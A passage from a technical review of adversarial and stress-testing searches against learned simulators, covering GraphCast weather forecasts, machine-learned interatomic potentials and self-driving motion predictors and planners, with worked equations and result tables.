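The same kind of search can also find changes that improve a forecast. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched what had later happened. This cut the ten-day error by more than 90%. Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved when they ran it from the same adjusted state, though it was still about 3–5°C too cold in places. They concluded that the adjustments mainly corrected errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state, rather than compensating for faults specific to GraphCast.

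A larger test weakened that conclusion. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) optimized 732 starting states from 2020. GraphCast's squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. At four days, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. They now think the adjustments mix real corrections with ones specific to GraphCast. Some of the gap may come from the conversion between models, because Pangu-Weather takes one past state instead of two and does not use vertical wind.

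They did not limit the size of the adjustments in their search, except to reset negative values of quantities such as humidity to zero. Even so, the adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an assimilated state. Judged by size alone, they are as realistic as Pu and colleagues' perturbations.

Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt that their method is an adversarial attack. One is that attacks maximize error while their method minimizes it. This reason is weak, because the WAAPO attack also minimizes an error, measured against a false forecast. A better reason is that the average adjustment has a coherent physical pattern. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that part of this circulation was too weak in the original starting states. But adding only the average adjustment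 to each starting state reduced the error by 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each case, which are harder to check against independent evidence.

In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty* (2025), Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues ran eight AI models from the optimized heatwave state and from another state that had produced an accurate forecast in a physics-based ensemble. Accuracy varied widely between the models. They also ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts with one of the models, NeuralGCM, and found that more than one starting state led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that the optimized states may produce accurate forecasts because their errors cancel the model's errors.

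Even a full transfer from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather would be weaker evidence than the transfer from FuXi to WRF. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5, the European weather centre's reconstruction of past weather, so they may share some errors. Vonich and Hakim leave a test in a physics-based model to future work.

### Real weather outside the training data

All of these searches start from a recorded state and move a short distance away, so they leave out weather unlike anything on record. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, published in PNAS in 2025, shows that models can fail on weather unlike their training data. The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data and another without any cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested both on Category 5 storms. The two were about equally accurate on global weather,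 but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained without the strong cyclones from just one ocean basin retained some skill there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

A generative prior fitted to the reduced dataset would exclude Category 5 storms, much as a prior fitted to small swings excludes the upright pendulum. However, the atmosphere produces Category 5 storms on its own.

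But networks can also do well outside their training data, as in Kindermans and Staats's second set of curves. The 2021 heatwave was more extreme than those in the AI models' training sets, yet Miyawaki and colleagues found that the models forecast it accurately up to a week ahead, and about as well as a leading physics-based model. Excluding in advance any states outside the training data would have hidden both this success and the failure on the cyclones.

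Limits drawn from physics-based forecasts can also be too narrow. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reports that about 6% of observed land temperatures that summer fell outside the range of a physics-based ensemble. Much of that could be due to the ensemble's size, since even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50 forecasts would miss about 4%. The study used a machine-learning ensemble of 7,424 forecasts to sample a wider range, but this helps with rare weather only if the network behaves realistically at the extremes.

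## Molecular models searched with an energy weight

The weather searches started from a recorded state and stayed close to it. A search over molecules can instead weight each state by its probability, because statistical physics gives the relative probability of any arrangement of the atoms at a known temperature. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) used this weighting in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*. In principle, their attack can reach rare but real states that a generator fitted to past data would leave out. But the weighting requires the energy of each state, which comes from the networks under attack.

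These networks are machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the total energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. A simulation moves the atoms a tiny step under those forces, recalculates the forces and repeats. The reference solver is usually density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* that a calculation that takes hours with such methods takes a network milliseconds.

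### Probability times disagreement

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues train a committee of five networks on the same task, each with different random starting weights. They then look for the atomic positions X that maximize

p(X) · σ²(X), where p(X) = exp(−E(X)/kT) / Q.

Here σ² is the variance of the five force predictions and E is the average predicted energy. T is a temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so each additional kT of energy makes a state about 2.7 times less likely. Q is the sum of the same exponential over the training data. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues point out that Q is not the molecule's true partition function, which would include every possible state. Since Q is constant during a search, it doesn't affect which state ranks highest.

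The search starts from a known geometry, shifts it slightly at random and then uses gradient ascent to increase the product of the variance σ² and the Boltzmann weight. The logarithm of this product is ln σ² − E/kT plus a constant. Moving to a higher energy therefore increases the product only if the variance grows by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) for each kT of added energy.

The researchers run DFT only on the final geometries, add the results to the training data, retrain the committee and attack again. On ammonia, each round had 30 attacks of 60 steps, so maximizing true error directly would have taken at least 1,800 DFT calculations per round instead of 30.

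Disagreement is a reasonable substitute because training pulls the networks together near the data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. But it measures only part of the error. If F_m is the force predicted by network m, F̄ the committee's average and F the true force, then

average of |F_m − F|² = average of |F_m − F̄|² + |F̄ − F|².

The attack maximizes the first term on the right, weighted by probability. The second term is the error the networks share, which their disagreement does not measure.

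### What the temperature lets through

The paper's simplest test replaces the molecule with a point on the surface

E = 10x⁴ − 10x² + 2x + 4y²,

which has two wells separated by a barrier. The table gives the weight exp(−E/kT) of three states relative to the bottom of the deeper well, at (−0.75, 0).

| State (x, y) | Energy above the deeper minimum | Weight at kT = 5 | Weight at kT = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
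| Bottom of the shallower well (0.65, 0) | 2.82 | 0.57 | 0.060 |
| Top of the barrier (0.10, 0) | 4.06 | 0.44 | 0.017 |
| Far up the wall (1.5, 1.5) | 44.1 | 0.00015 | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At kT = 5, the search selects the barrier over the deeper minimum if the committee's variance is at least 2.3 times as large at the barrier. At kT = 1, the variance has to be 58 times as large. The temperature, which the researcher chooses, therefore determines which rare states the search can find.

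Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues used kT = 5. They trained the first committee only on points with E below −2, which all lie in the deeper well, so it predicted only one well. After several rounds of attacks, the committee reproduced both wells and the barrier. They repeated the experiment more than 100 times and compared it with random displacements of known points. The random method collected more data, but its error was two to three times as large. Many of its points landed far up the walls, and their median energy was about ten times higher.

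### Ammonia and alanine dipeptide

Ammonia is a shallow pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens, and it can turn inside out like an umbrella. It must cross an energy barrier to do so, and the networks should predict that barrier correctly. The researchers began with 78 geometries displaced from the resting shape along its natural vibrations. They set kT to 20 kcal/mol (about 10,000 K) so that disagreement would limit the search more than energy did.

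The first committee's predicted barrier was about 1 kcal/mol too low. One round of 30 attacks reduced the error to less than 0.25 kcal/mol, although nobody had added the inversion path to the training data. The researchers also ran 100 short simulations at each of six temperatures between 500 and 1,000 K. They counted a run as unstable if hydrogen atoms came too close together or flew apart, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the resting molecule.

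Every run failed with the first committee. With the third, 83% of runs were stable, compared with 63% for a committee trained on random displacements. Some of this gap may reflect the amount of data, since two rounds of attacks supplied 60 new geometries, while the paper reports sets of 30 and 100 random ones.

Alanine dipeptide is harder because it has 22 atoms and can twist around two of its bonds. The reference for this molecule was a conventional force field, a formula with fitted constants, so the test measures how well the networks reproduce that formula rather than how well they match quantum chemistry. The first committee trained on 10,000 snapshots from simulations at 1,200 K.

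Attacks that moved every atom independently enlarged the training set by about 20% without making simulations more stable. Attacks on just the two twist angles, 50 per round, worked much better. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues explain that small shifts of individual atoms rarely add up to a twist. That is plausible, but the two searches also used different temperatures, with kT set to 3 kcal/mol for the atoms and 20 kcal/mol for the angles. The lower temperature may have kept the atom search closer to its starting points.

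Setting the temperature high makes physical sense for a molecule of this size because the formula weights each arrangement without accounting for how many similar ones exist. If the molecule's 60 vibrations behave like springs, each stores ½kT on average, so a typical arrangement at 300 K lies about 18 kcal/mol above the minimum. At the true kT of 0.6 kcal/mol, the weight of this arrangement would be ten trillion times lower than that of the minimum, while raising kT to 20 kcal/mol makes it 0.41 times that of the minimum.

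The researchers then started simulations at 300 K from 324 combinations of the two angles. Simulations using the seventh committee stayed stable for much longer than those using the first from most starting points, but not from points near (0, 0), where the molecule's energy is very high.

### A weight taken from the model under attack

The predicted energy is least reliable far from the training data, where the search is supposed to go. If it is too high there, the search can miss a real state, even one that is easy to reach. If the first committee in the double-well test had continued the deeper well as a parabola, with the correct curvature at the bottom, it would have placed the barrier 17.5 above the minimum instead of 4.06, and the bottom of the second well 47 above the minimum instead of 2.8. At kT = 5, the second well's weight would fall from 0.57 to 0.00008. The second well would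 then score higher than the deeper minimum only if the variance there were about 12,600 times as large.

The actual search found the second well because it worked outwards in stages. Each round added true energies at the edge of the known region, which lowered the false wall and let the next round go further. This can stall if the networks all predict the same false wall, since the search looks for places where their predictions differ.

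A predicted energy that is too low is an error less likely to last, because it raises the state's weight and so draws the search to that state, where DFT reveals the error. In a one-dimensional version of the double well, the networks predicted negative energies far outside the training data, and the attack would have continued towards infinity if it had not been limited to a fixed number of steps.

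Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, found both kinds of error in real materials. They trained networks for 112 solids, with average energy errors below 1 meV per atom for all of them, but for ten of the solids the networks' energy surfaces had false or missing features. In copper iodide, defects form spontaneously at room temperature, but the networks had no stable defect state, and 30 simulations of a nanosecond each never produced one. In AgGaSe₂, the networks predicted a stable defect that does not exist in DFT.

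Kang and colleagues corrected these errors with a selection rule that multiplies a disagreement score by a penalty on predicted energy, so it has the same circularity. The penalty begins one standard deviation above the average energy in the test data and cuts a state's chance of selection to about 2% at three standard deviations. That was lenient enough for copper iodide, where the networks reproduced the defect after five rounds without prior information about it.

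Correcting the false state in AgGaSe₂ depended more on luck, because a simulation had to reach that state first. The researchers tried three measures of disagreement, and only the run that used disagreement in forces reached it.

General-purpose potentials, which cover much of the periodic table, tend to predict energies that rise too slowly as atoms move away from a stable structure. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes this systematic "softening". An energy-weighted search would then give distorted structures too much weight. This is less harmful than the opposite error because it would waste some DFT calculations but hide fewer real states. Softening is a tendency across many structures, however, and a potential could still predict a falsely high energy barrier in a particular one.

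### The configurations left out of training

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded attacked geometries of alanine dipeptide with extremely high energies, such as those above 200 kcal/mol, because including them interfered with training. As a result, the final committee never learned the region around (0, 0) and predicted a ring-shaped barrier there. The researchers argue that no simulation in normal use could cross such a barrier, so the networks may not need to learn what lies inside it.

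This argument is convincing for the real molecule at 300 K, because its energy stays within several kcal/mol of the typical 18 kcal/mol, and 200 kcal/mol is more than 300 times kT. But a simulation runs on the learned energies, so the barrier protects it only if the networks predict one in every direction.

In the ammonia test, every simulation with the first committee ended in an unphysical state, although ammonia would not be expected to fall apart within 5 picoseconds at 500 K. The problem is not limited to early versions of a network. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) reports unphysical minima in all the learned potentials it compares and warns that they may carry significant statistical weight, in which case an ordinary simulation could spend much of its time in states that the real molecule never enters.

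The reply also fails when people use a potential for something other than simulation at a fixed temperature. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), one learned potential has a "hole", a false energy basin where a few atoms sit only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, compared with about 3.5 Å in a normal lead crystal. Thermal sampling never entered the hole, and the researchers call it thermodynamically irrelevant. But many structures fell into it during geometry optimization, which moves atoms downhill in energy from their starting positions. A different optimization program produced fewer of these structures, so the choice of algorithm affects which errors a user encounters.

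Searches for new crystals rely on this kind of optimization, often from very unusual starting structures. Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, count such searches among the most demanding uses of general-purpose potentials, because they involve atomic arrangements absent from the training data. The 12 families of potentials they tested ranged from nearly as good as quantum calculations to essentially useless at separating competing structures. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that several published searches have settled on unphysical structures for which DFT optimization does not converge. A planner that seeks high-scoring states is more like these searches than like a molecule at room temperature.

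### When the networks agree and are wrong

An attack that maximizes disagreement between networks works only if disagreement keeps rising with the error. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this on carbon with committees of 100 networks, stretching and compressing three crystals by up to 10%. When they stretched diamond, the predicted energy wrongly levelled off instead of rising, and the networks' predictions largely agreed. Outside the training data, disagreement often stopped growing, or even shrank, as the error increased. The attack would have no gradient to follow towards these high-error states.

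Cezar and colleagues search for geometries with a chosen error, typically 100 meV/Å, rather than the largest possible error. To do this, they first fit a curve that converts disagreement into expected error. They use no Boltzmann weight, although they can add a penalty on large forces. On liquid water, the average error was close to the target, but the same search without the conversion overshot the target by a factor of about two. The conversion became unreliable above about 200 meV/Å, so the method is better at producing useful training data than at finding the worst failures. Starting from a single water structure, the better of two network designs needed only about 80 training structures before all its simulations were stable.

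*Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution* also used the original attack, for a potential that describes reactions between silica and water, until its networks could simulate bulk material. It then switched to finding which atoms contributed most to the networks' disagreement, because attacks on bulk material would not produce the small clusters that made up its training data.

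Chepkasov and colleagues surveyed more than seventy studies in which researchers chose new training data by uncertainty or similar measures. For potentials built for a single material, this method often cut the number of reference calculations by a factor of ten or more. Many teams now use it to choose extra data for fine-tuning general-purpose potentials. But in several recent comparisons, committee disagreement tracked true error only weakly, and in at least one case random selection produced a better potential.

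Some evidence also supports disagreement as a measure of uncertainty for general-purpose potentials. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) describes a version of the potential MACE-MP-0 with several output layers, whose disagreement correlated well with the force error. The researchers excluded force components on which the original model was wrong by more than 5 eV/Å, so the result may not extend to the worst failures. In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of different pretrained potentials. This let them use 4% of the DFT calculations to build a tungsten potential about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT.

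Using different designs helps only if they make different mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) describes the failures of three general-purpose potentials, CHGNet, TensorNet and MACE, as largely disjoint, but the reported failure rates contradict this for two of them. TensorNet failed on 75.7% of 5,000 structures and MACE on 73.2%, so at least 48.9% of the structures must be failures for both.

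In *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) looked directly for shared mistakes. They shifted the atoms of a crystal slightly in a chosen direction and checked whether the energy curved upwards, as it does in a stable structure, or downwards. When MACE, CHGNet and a third potential, M3GNet, split two to one, DFT confirmed the majority in 55 of the 57 cases where it predicted upward curvature, but in only 5 of the 56 where it predicted downward curvature.

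A search based on disagreement might still flag those split votes, but it would be more likely to miss cases in which all three potentials agree. DFT contradicted 9 of 14 unanimous predictions of downward curvature. The models already predicted unusually low curvature in these directions, so these results don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

Such errors can create states that do not exist. The researchers took ten extra minima predicted by the potentials and relaxed the atoms from there with DFT. Nine returned to the original structure, so they were spurious counterexamples of a kind that only the reference solver can identify. Liu, Wang and Shen also propose a realizability check that needs less computation, running DFT on two small displacements in opposite directions. The check rejected nine of 12 new cases in which a potential predicted an instability.

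Physical knowledge can also expose errors that models share, without relying on disagreement between models. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposes ways in which a potential might violate physics, tests them with simulations that need little compute, and refers the most suspicious cases to human experts. The agent found that MACE-MPA-0 gives some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine a higher energy when attached to a surface than when separate from it. By comparing several potentials, it traced the anomaly to a probable fault in the training data.

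## Traffic predictors attacked with drivable trajectories

Self-driving cars also rely on a learned simulator, called a motion predictor. It takes the positions of nearby road users over the past second or more, often with a map, and predicts their positions over the next few seconds. The car's planner then picks a path that stays clear of the predicted ones. Researchers who attack molecular models can run DFT on any geometry they find, but the reference for a motion predictor is a human driver, who can't be rerun on a new input.

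A nearby driver can influence a traffic predictor's output by driving slightly oddly. To find out how, researchers shift the past points of a recorded path, run the predictor, and measure the average distance between the predicted positions and the vehicle's actual later positions. They then adjust the shifts to increase that distance, though the attack only matters if a car can drive the altered path.

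### One metre in half a second

Suppose a dataset records a car's position every Δt seconds. From three consecutive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ along the road, the acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt².

Moving the middle point forward by δ changes the acceleration there by −2δ/Δt². With δ = 1 m and Δt = 0.5 s, the change is −8 m/s², about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. The accelerations at the two neighbouring points each rise by 4 m/s², so the car would have to accelerate sharply, brake hard and accelerate sharply again within about two seconds.

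Faster sampling makes this worse. With points 0.1 s apart, the same 1 m shift changes the acceleration by 200 m/s², or 20 times gravity, and keeping the change to 8 m/s² limits the shift to 4 cm. So a search that moves each point freely will nearly always return a path that no car can drive, even if every point stays in its lane.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lets each trajectory point move by up to 1 m and requires speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. If a change breaks any of these limits, the method scales down the whole change by a single factor until it meets them all.

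In tests on 100 scenes from each of three datasets of city and highway recordings, the attacks raised the average prediction error of three predictors by 167%, and 62.2% of attacks pushed the prediction more than half a lane's width off. On one city dataset, Apolloscape, the error still rose by 86% when no point could move more than 20 cm. When the attacks had to keep the prediction wrong for three seconds, the share exceeding half a lane on that dataset fell from 53.6% to 22%. In one scene, a car driving straight ahead seemed to be changing lanes, and the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo driving software required braking at 12 m/s², which could easily cause a rear-end collision.

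The attacked paths change acceleration unusually often. A simple threshold on the variance of acceleration caught 88% of them but also flagged 27% of normal paths. Zhang and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the attacked paths could occur naturally. This evidence is fairly weak, because limits taken from a dataset reflect its measurement errors. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that the highest recorded acceleration in nuScenes, another dataset Zhang and colleagues used, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage.

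### Searching over the controls

Cao and colleagues search over what the driver does instead of where the car is. They use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. At each time step, it updates the speed v, the heading θ and the position (x, y):

v ← v + aΔt
θ ← θ + vκΔt
x ← x + v cos θ Δt
y ← y + v sin θ Δt

The controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius and depends on the steering angle. The attack has four steps:

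1. Find controls that take the model car through the recorded points, using a time step much shorter than the half-second between recordings.
2. Drive the model car with those controls and run the predictor on the resulting path.
3. Trace the prediction error back through the predictor and the bicycle model to the controls, and change them slightly to increase it. Penalties discourage collisions and straying more than 1 m from the recorded path.
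4. Clip the controls to what real vehicles can do, and repeat 30 times.

They compared this with the attack by Zhang and colleagues on 150 nuScenes scenes. They also ran a corrected version of that attack, which takes its limits from real vehicles and restricts curvature instead of the rate of heading change. The table gives the average prediction error in metres over six seconds.

| Predictor | No attack | Zhang's limits | Corrected limits | Controls, present state fixed | Controls, starting state fixed |
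|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With Zhang's limits, 9–14% of the paths turned more sharply than a car can. Correcting the limits eliminated these paths but also nearly all the failures, since the error then rose by at most 7 cm. The control search broke no limits and raised the error by 1.3–1.6 m, so the corrected position search had missed failures on drivable paths.

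The reason is probably the same one that made projection fail for the pendulum bob. Almost any change to individual positions breaks a limit somewhere, and shrinking the whole change to fix one bad point leaves little of it. A search over controls produces only drivable paths, so they don't need to be fixed afterward.

However, the last column probably overstates the predictors' errors. When the search fixes only the starting state, it can alter the car's speed and heading at the moment of prediction, so the car's actual future path may change too. At 10 m/s, turning the car by 3° moves a straight-line forecast by 1.7 m on average over the next six seconds, about as much as the attacks raised the error. The attack that fixes the present state avoids this problem, and it raised the error by only 0.3–0.6 m.

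Unrealistic attacks also make poor training data. Training AgentFormer on the attacks with Zhang's limits raised its error under those attacks from 2.34 m to 2.72 m, whereas training it on the control attacks cut its error under them from 3.39 m to 2.54 m.

### Keeping the recorded future possible

Both teams compared the prediction for an altered past with the future recorded after the original past. In Sun's terms, this measures L2, not the true error L3. If the recorded car turned left but the attack leaves it going too fast to make the turn, the score would count a correct prediction that it will go straight as a failure.

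Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) address this in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* by altering the car's controls for the future as well as the past. The car must be able to continue from its altered past along a path within 0.9 m of the recorded one. They tested Trajectron++'s predictions 1.2 s ahead on 1,024 left turns, sampled every 0.1 s, by 16 people in a driving simulator. No attack could move a past position by more than 0.9 m.

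| What the search changes | Average error | Average acceleration of the altered past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with Zhang's limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future restricted too | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Zhang's limits hardly helped here. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to several crashes in the data, which widened the permitted range of accelerations far beyond normal driving.

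In the table, only about 3% of the increase in error remains when the path must be drivable and the recorded turn must still be possible, but part of that drop comes from a weak search. Under the same restriction, an attack that maximized the error at the last time step reached an average error of 0.581 m, so the restriction allows errors at least that large, five times the normal error. The attack that maximized the average error directly reached less than half of that 0.581 m.

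The surviving failures are much bigger on other data. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of attack on recordings from German roundabouts. With shifts of at most 25 cm, the error of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m. The error of a second predictor, ADAPT, started higher, at 0.537 m, but rose only to 0.655 m. The paper's defence averages the predictions for 20 randomly disturbed copies of the past path. When the controls were disturbed in this way during both training and use, the best version cut Trajectron++'s error under attack from 4.989 m to 0.487 m, but tripled its error without an attack.

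The 2025 study also looked for paths that end in a crash with the self-driving car while the prediction still shows an ordinary turn. The control search found such a path in 72% of scenes, typically without moving any past point by more than about 7 cm. The average error against the recorded future was about the same as without an attack, so these cases would not have shown up in the usual score. Not all of these cases are clearly prediction errors, because a driver can decide to swerve after the prediction is made. A past this close to an ordinary turn is compatible with either future, and the planner still has to allow for both.

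More recent attacks need less information about the predictor. *DTP-Attack* (2026) uses only yes-or-no answers about whether an attack worked, and it drops hand-set limits because they capture real vehicle dynamics poorly.

### STRIVE and the learned traffic model

People rarely take many of the paths that a car can drive. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) describes STRIVE, a method that restricts the search to behaviour that is plausible as well as drivable. It attacks a driving planner rather than a motion predictor. This avoids the problem of the missing reference, because researchers can rerun a planner as often as they like, and a crash is a failure whatever a human driver would have done next.

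A generative prior conditioned on the scene restricts the search. Given two seconds of past motion and a map, the prior assigns each vehicle a Gaussian distribution over a latent code of 32 numbers. A decoder turns the codes into accelerations and passes them through the bicycle model, so even an unlikely code produces a path consistent with that model. The search adjusts all the vehicles' codes at once to make one vehicle collide with the planner's car. Its objective includes a penalty of −w log p(z) for each code z, where p is the prior and w is a weight.

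STRIVE penalises vehicles for departing from ordinary traffic behaviour. The penalty's weight w is 1 for bystanders but falls to 0.005 for a vehicle about to crash into the planner's car. Rempe and colleagues lowered it for the attacker because the training data contain no collisions, and the attacker struggled to cause one when the penalty was large.

They tested it on a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, in 496 scenes where a collision seemed feasible. The table shows the results of removing parts of the restriction. "Avoidable" is the share of crashes for which a second search found a safe path, and a higher unlikelihood means the attacker's behaviour is less likely under the prior.

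| Version | Scenes with a crash | Avoidable | Unlikelihood of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.4% | 86.8% | 556 |
| No penalty for unlikely codes | 27.2% | 83.9% | 572 |
| No penalty for leaving the road or hitting other vehicles | 38.0% | 82.1% | 541 |
| No penalty for departing from the recorded scene | 34.6% | 80.1% | 612 |
| As in the row above, with the attacker held fully to the prior | 30.5% | 76.1% | 110 |

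Holding the attacker fully to the prior cut the share of scenes with a crash from 34.6% to 30.5%, a loss of about 20 scenes. This loss is modest given that the resulting behaviour is far more normal under the model. The penalties for leaving the road and hitting other vehicles reduced the share by more than twice as much.

Rempe and colleagues also searched over one attacker's accelerations in the bicycle model, without a traffic prior. They compared the two methods on 139 scenes where both caused a crash, using a planner that replays a recorded drive. STRIVE's attackers accelerated half as hard, and 83.5% of its crashes were avoidable, compared with 73.4% for the other method. STRIVE's attackers were also much more likely under the traffic model, but this comparison favours STRIVE because it uses that model in its search.

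### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

If three cars box in the planner's car and ram it, we learn little about the planner from the crash. STRIVE therefore keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and searches for a safe path for the planner's car. If it finds none, it discards the scene.

This solvability filter passes some scenes it should reject and rejects some it should pass. The search has access to the whole future, so its solution can start evading before any sign of an attack. In one example, the planner's car avoids a crash in a roundabout by never entering it. A scene can therefore pass the filter even if no driver could have seen the danger in time.

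The filter also discards some crashes that the planner could have avoided. Rempe and colleagues ran their planner with many different settings in scenes that passed the filter and scenes that failed it. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenes that passed, compared with 11.8% in scenes that failed. So even a simple planner that cannot change lanes could avoid the crash in some of the discarded scenes. The filter's search for a safe path can miss an emergency manoeuvre because it is local and biased towards likely driving.

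STRIVE also leaves out attacks from behind, because being hit from behind is usually the other driver's fault. In early runs, an attacker in front braked suddenly, the planner's car braked in response, and a third vehicle hit it from behind. Rempe and colleagues added a penalty to suppress such crashes. But unnecessary hard braking is the danger that Zhang and colleagues found in Apollo's planning rules, so a developer who relied only on STRIVE could overlook it.

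### Steering diffusion models towards a crash

Most of the recent successors replace STRIVE's traffic model with a diffusion model, which produces paths by removing noise step by step, as GenCast does for weather. Guidance adds a small push towards a crash at each step. Ideally, the result is a sample from

p(x) · exp(λJ(x)),

where p(x) is the model's probability for the paths x, J(x) is higher for more dangerous paths, and λ is the strength of the push. The molecular attack multiplied probability by disagreement in much the same way. Here, paths that the model rates as a thousand times less likely come up equally often only if λJ is higher by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A larger λ finds more crashes and strays further from ordinary traffic.

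J usually combines several aims. In SAFE-SIM, a method covered in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the guidance promotes a collision, manages the vehicles' relative speed and time to collision, stops the other vehicles from hitting each other and keeps the attacker on the road. The weights of these terms need careful tuning, which a second survey, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), lists as a weakness. Repeated guidance is also slow, which *RiskFlow* (2026) addresses by generating the paths in a single step.

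Several methods combine the learned prior with a vehicle model. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) takes a diffusion model trained to plan a car's own path and uses guidance to make it generate the attacking vehicle's path. A controller tracks that path with a bicycle model while the planner under test reacts.

There is no standard measure of realism. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) counts the runs in which any vehicle leaves the road and treats a high rate as a sign of invalid attacks. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) compares the shapes of generated and real paths in three ways:

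- Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, neither turning back.
- Dynamic time warping matches up the points of two paths in order, allowing for differences in timing, and adds up the distances.
- Symmetrized segment-path distance averages how far the points on each path are from the other path, ignoring direction.

*CrashDiffuser* scored best of the methods compared on the first two and competitively on the third. It did worse than some of them on a separate realism distance, because forcing a crash with a planner that reacts often takes harder braking, acceleration or steering than is normal in traffic. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the same tension across the field, where attacks without enough restriction look unrealistic and strict realism may make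 them less effective.

These measures can also count real behaviour as unrealistic. A car that mounts the kerb raises the off-road rate, although drivers sometimes lose control. If a car driving the wrong way down a lane is compared with an ordinary path in that lane, the third distance can be zero while the first two are large.

### Behaviour too rare to try

The restrictions differ most in how they treat wrong-way driving. People do sometimes drive on the wrong side of the road. *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists this among the rare behaviours that matter for safety, and notes that roadworks can direct traffic into the opposite lane. Cao and colleagues, however, treat a STRIVE scene in which the attacker drives in the oncoming lane as evidence that STRIVE is unrealistic. They also argue that models trained on safe driving cannot generate rare cases well.

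The bicycle model allows wrong-way driving because a car can physically do it. AdvDO still strongly discourages it by penalizing movement more than 1 m from the recorded path. STRIVE generated a wrong-way driver because it relaxes the prior for the attacker. At full strength, the prior would probably make such a driver too unlikely for the search to produce.

Even the relaxed prior has gaps. Rempe and colleagues report that STRIVE has trouble making a parked car pull out, an everyday hazard that rarely appears in the training data. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that 0.73% of the vehicles in a large driving dataset made a U-turn and 1.13% reversed, mostly to leave a parking space. Its simulated drivers did badly when the researchers placed goals behind them.

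Recorded traffic also reflects how people respond to ordinary drivers. If the predictor forecasts that others will give way whenever the planner cuts in, the planner may cut in far more often than any human in the data. A prior fitted to those data contains little information about how people would react to such frequent cutting in, although the planner can easily drive that way.

One way to reach rarer behaviour is to stop judging realism by the prior's likelihood. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains an attacker to reduce the planner's overall score. Its paths were less likely under the pretrained prior than those of an earlier method, CAT, but received comparable scores on a separate realism penalty. It also found failures other than crashes, such as a car stalling at a junction.

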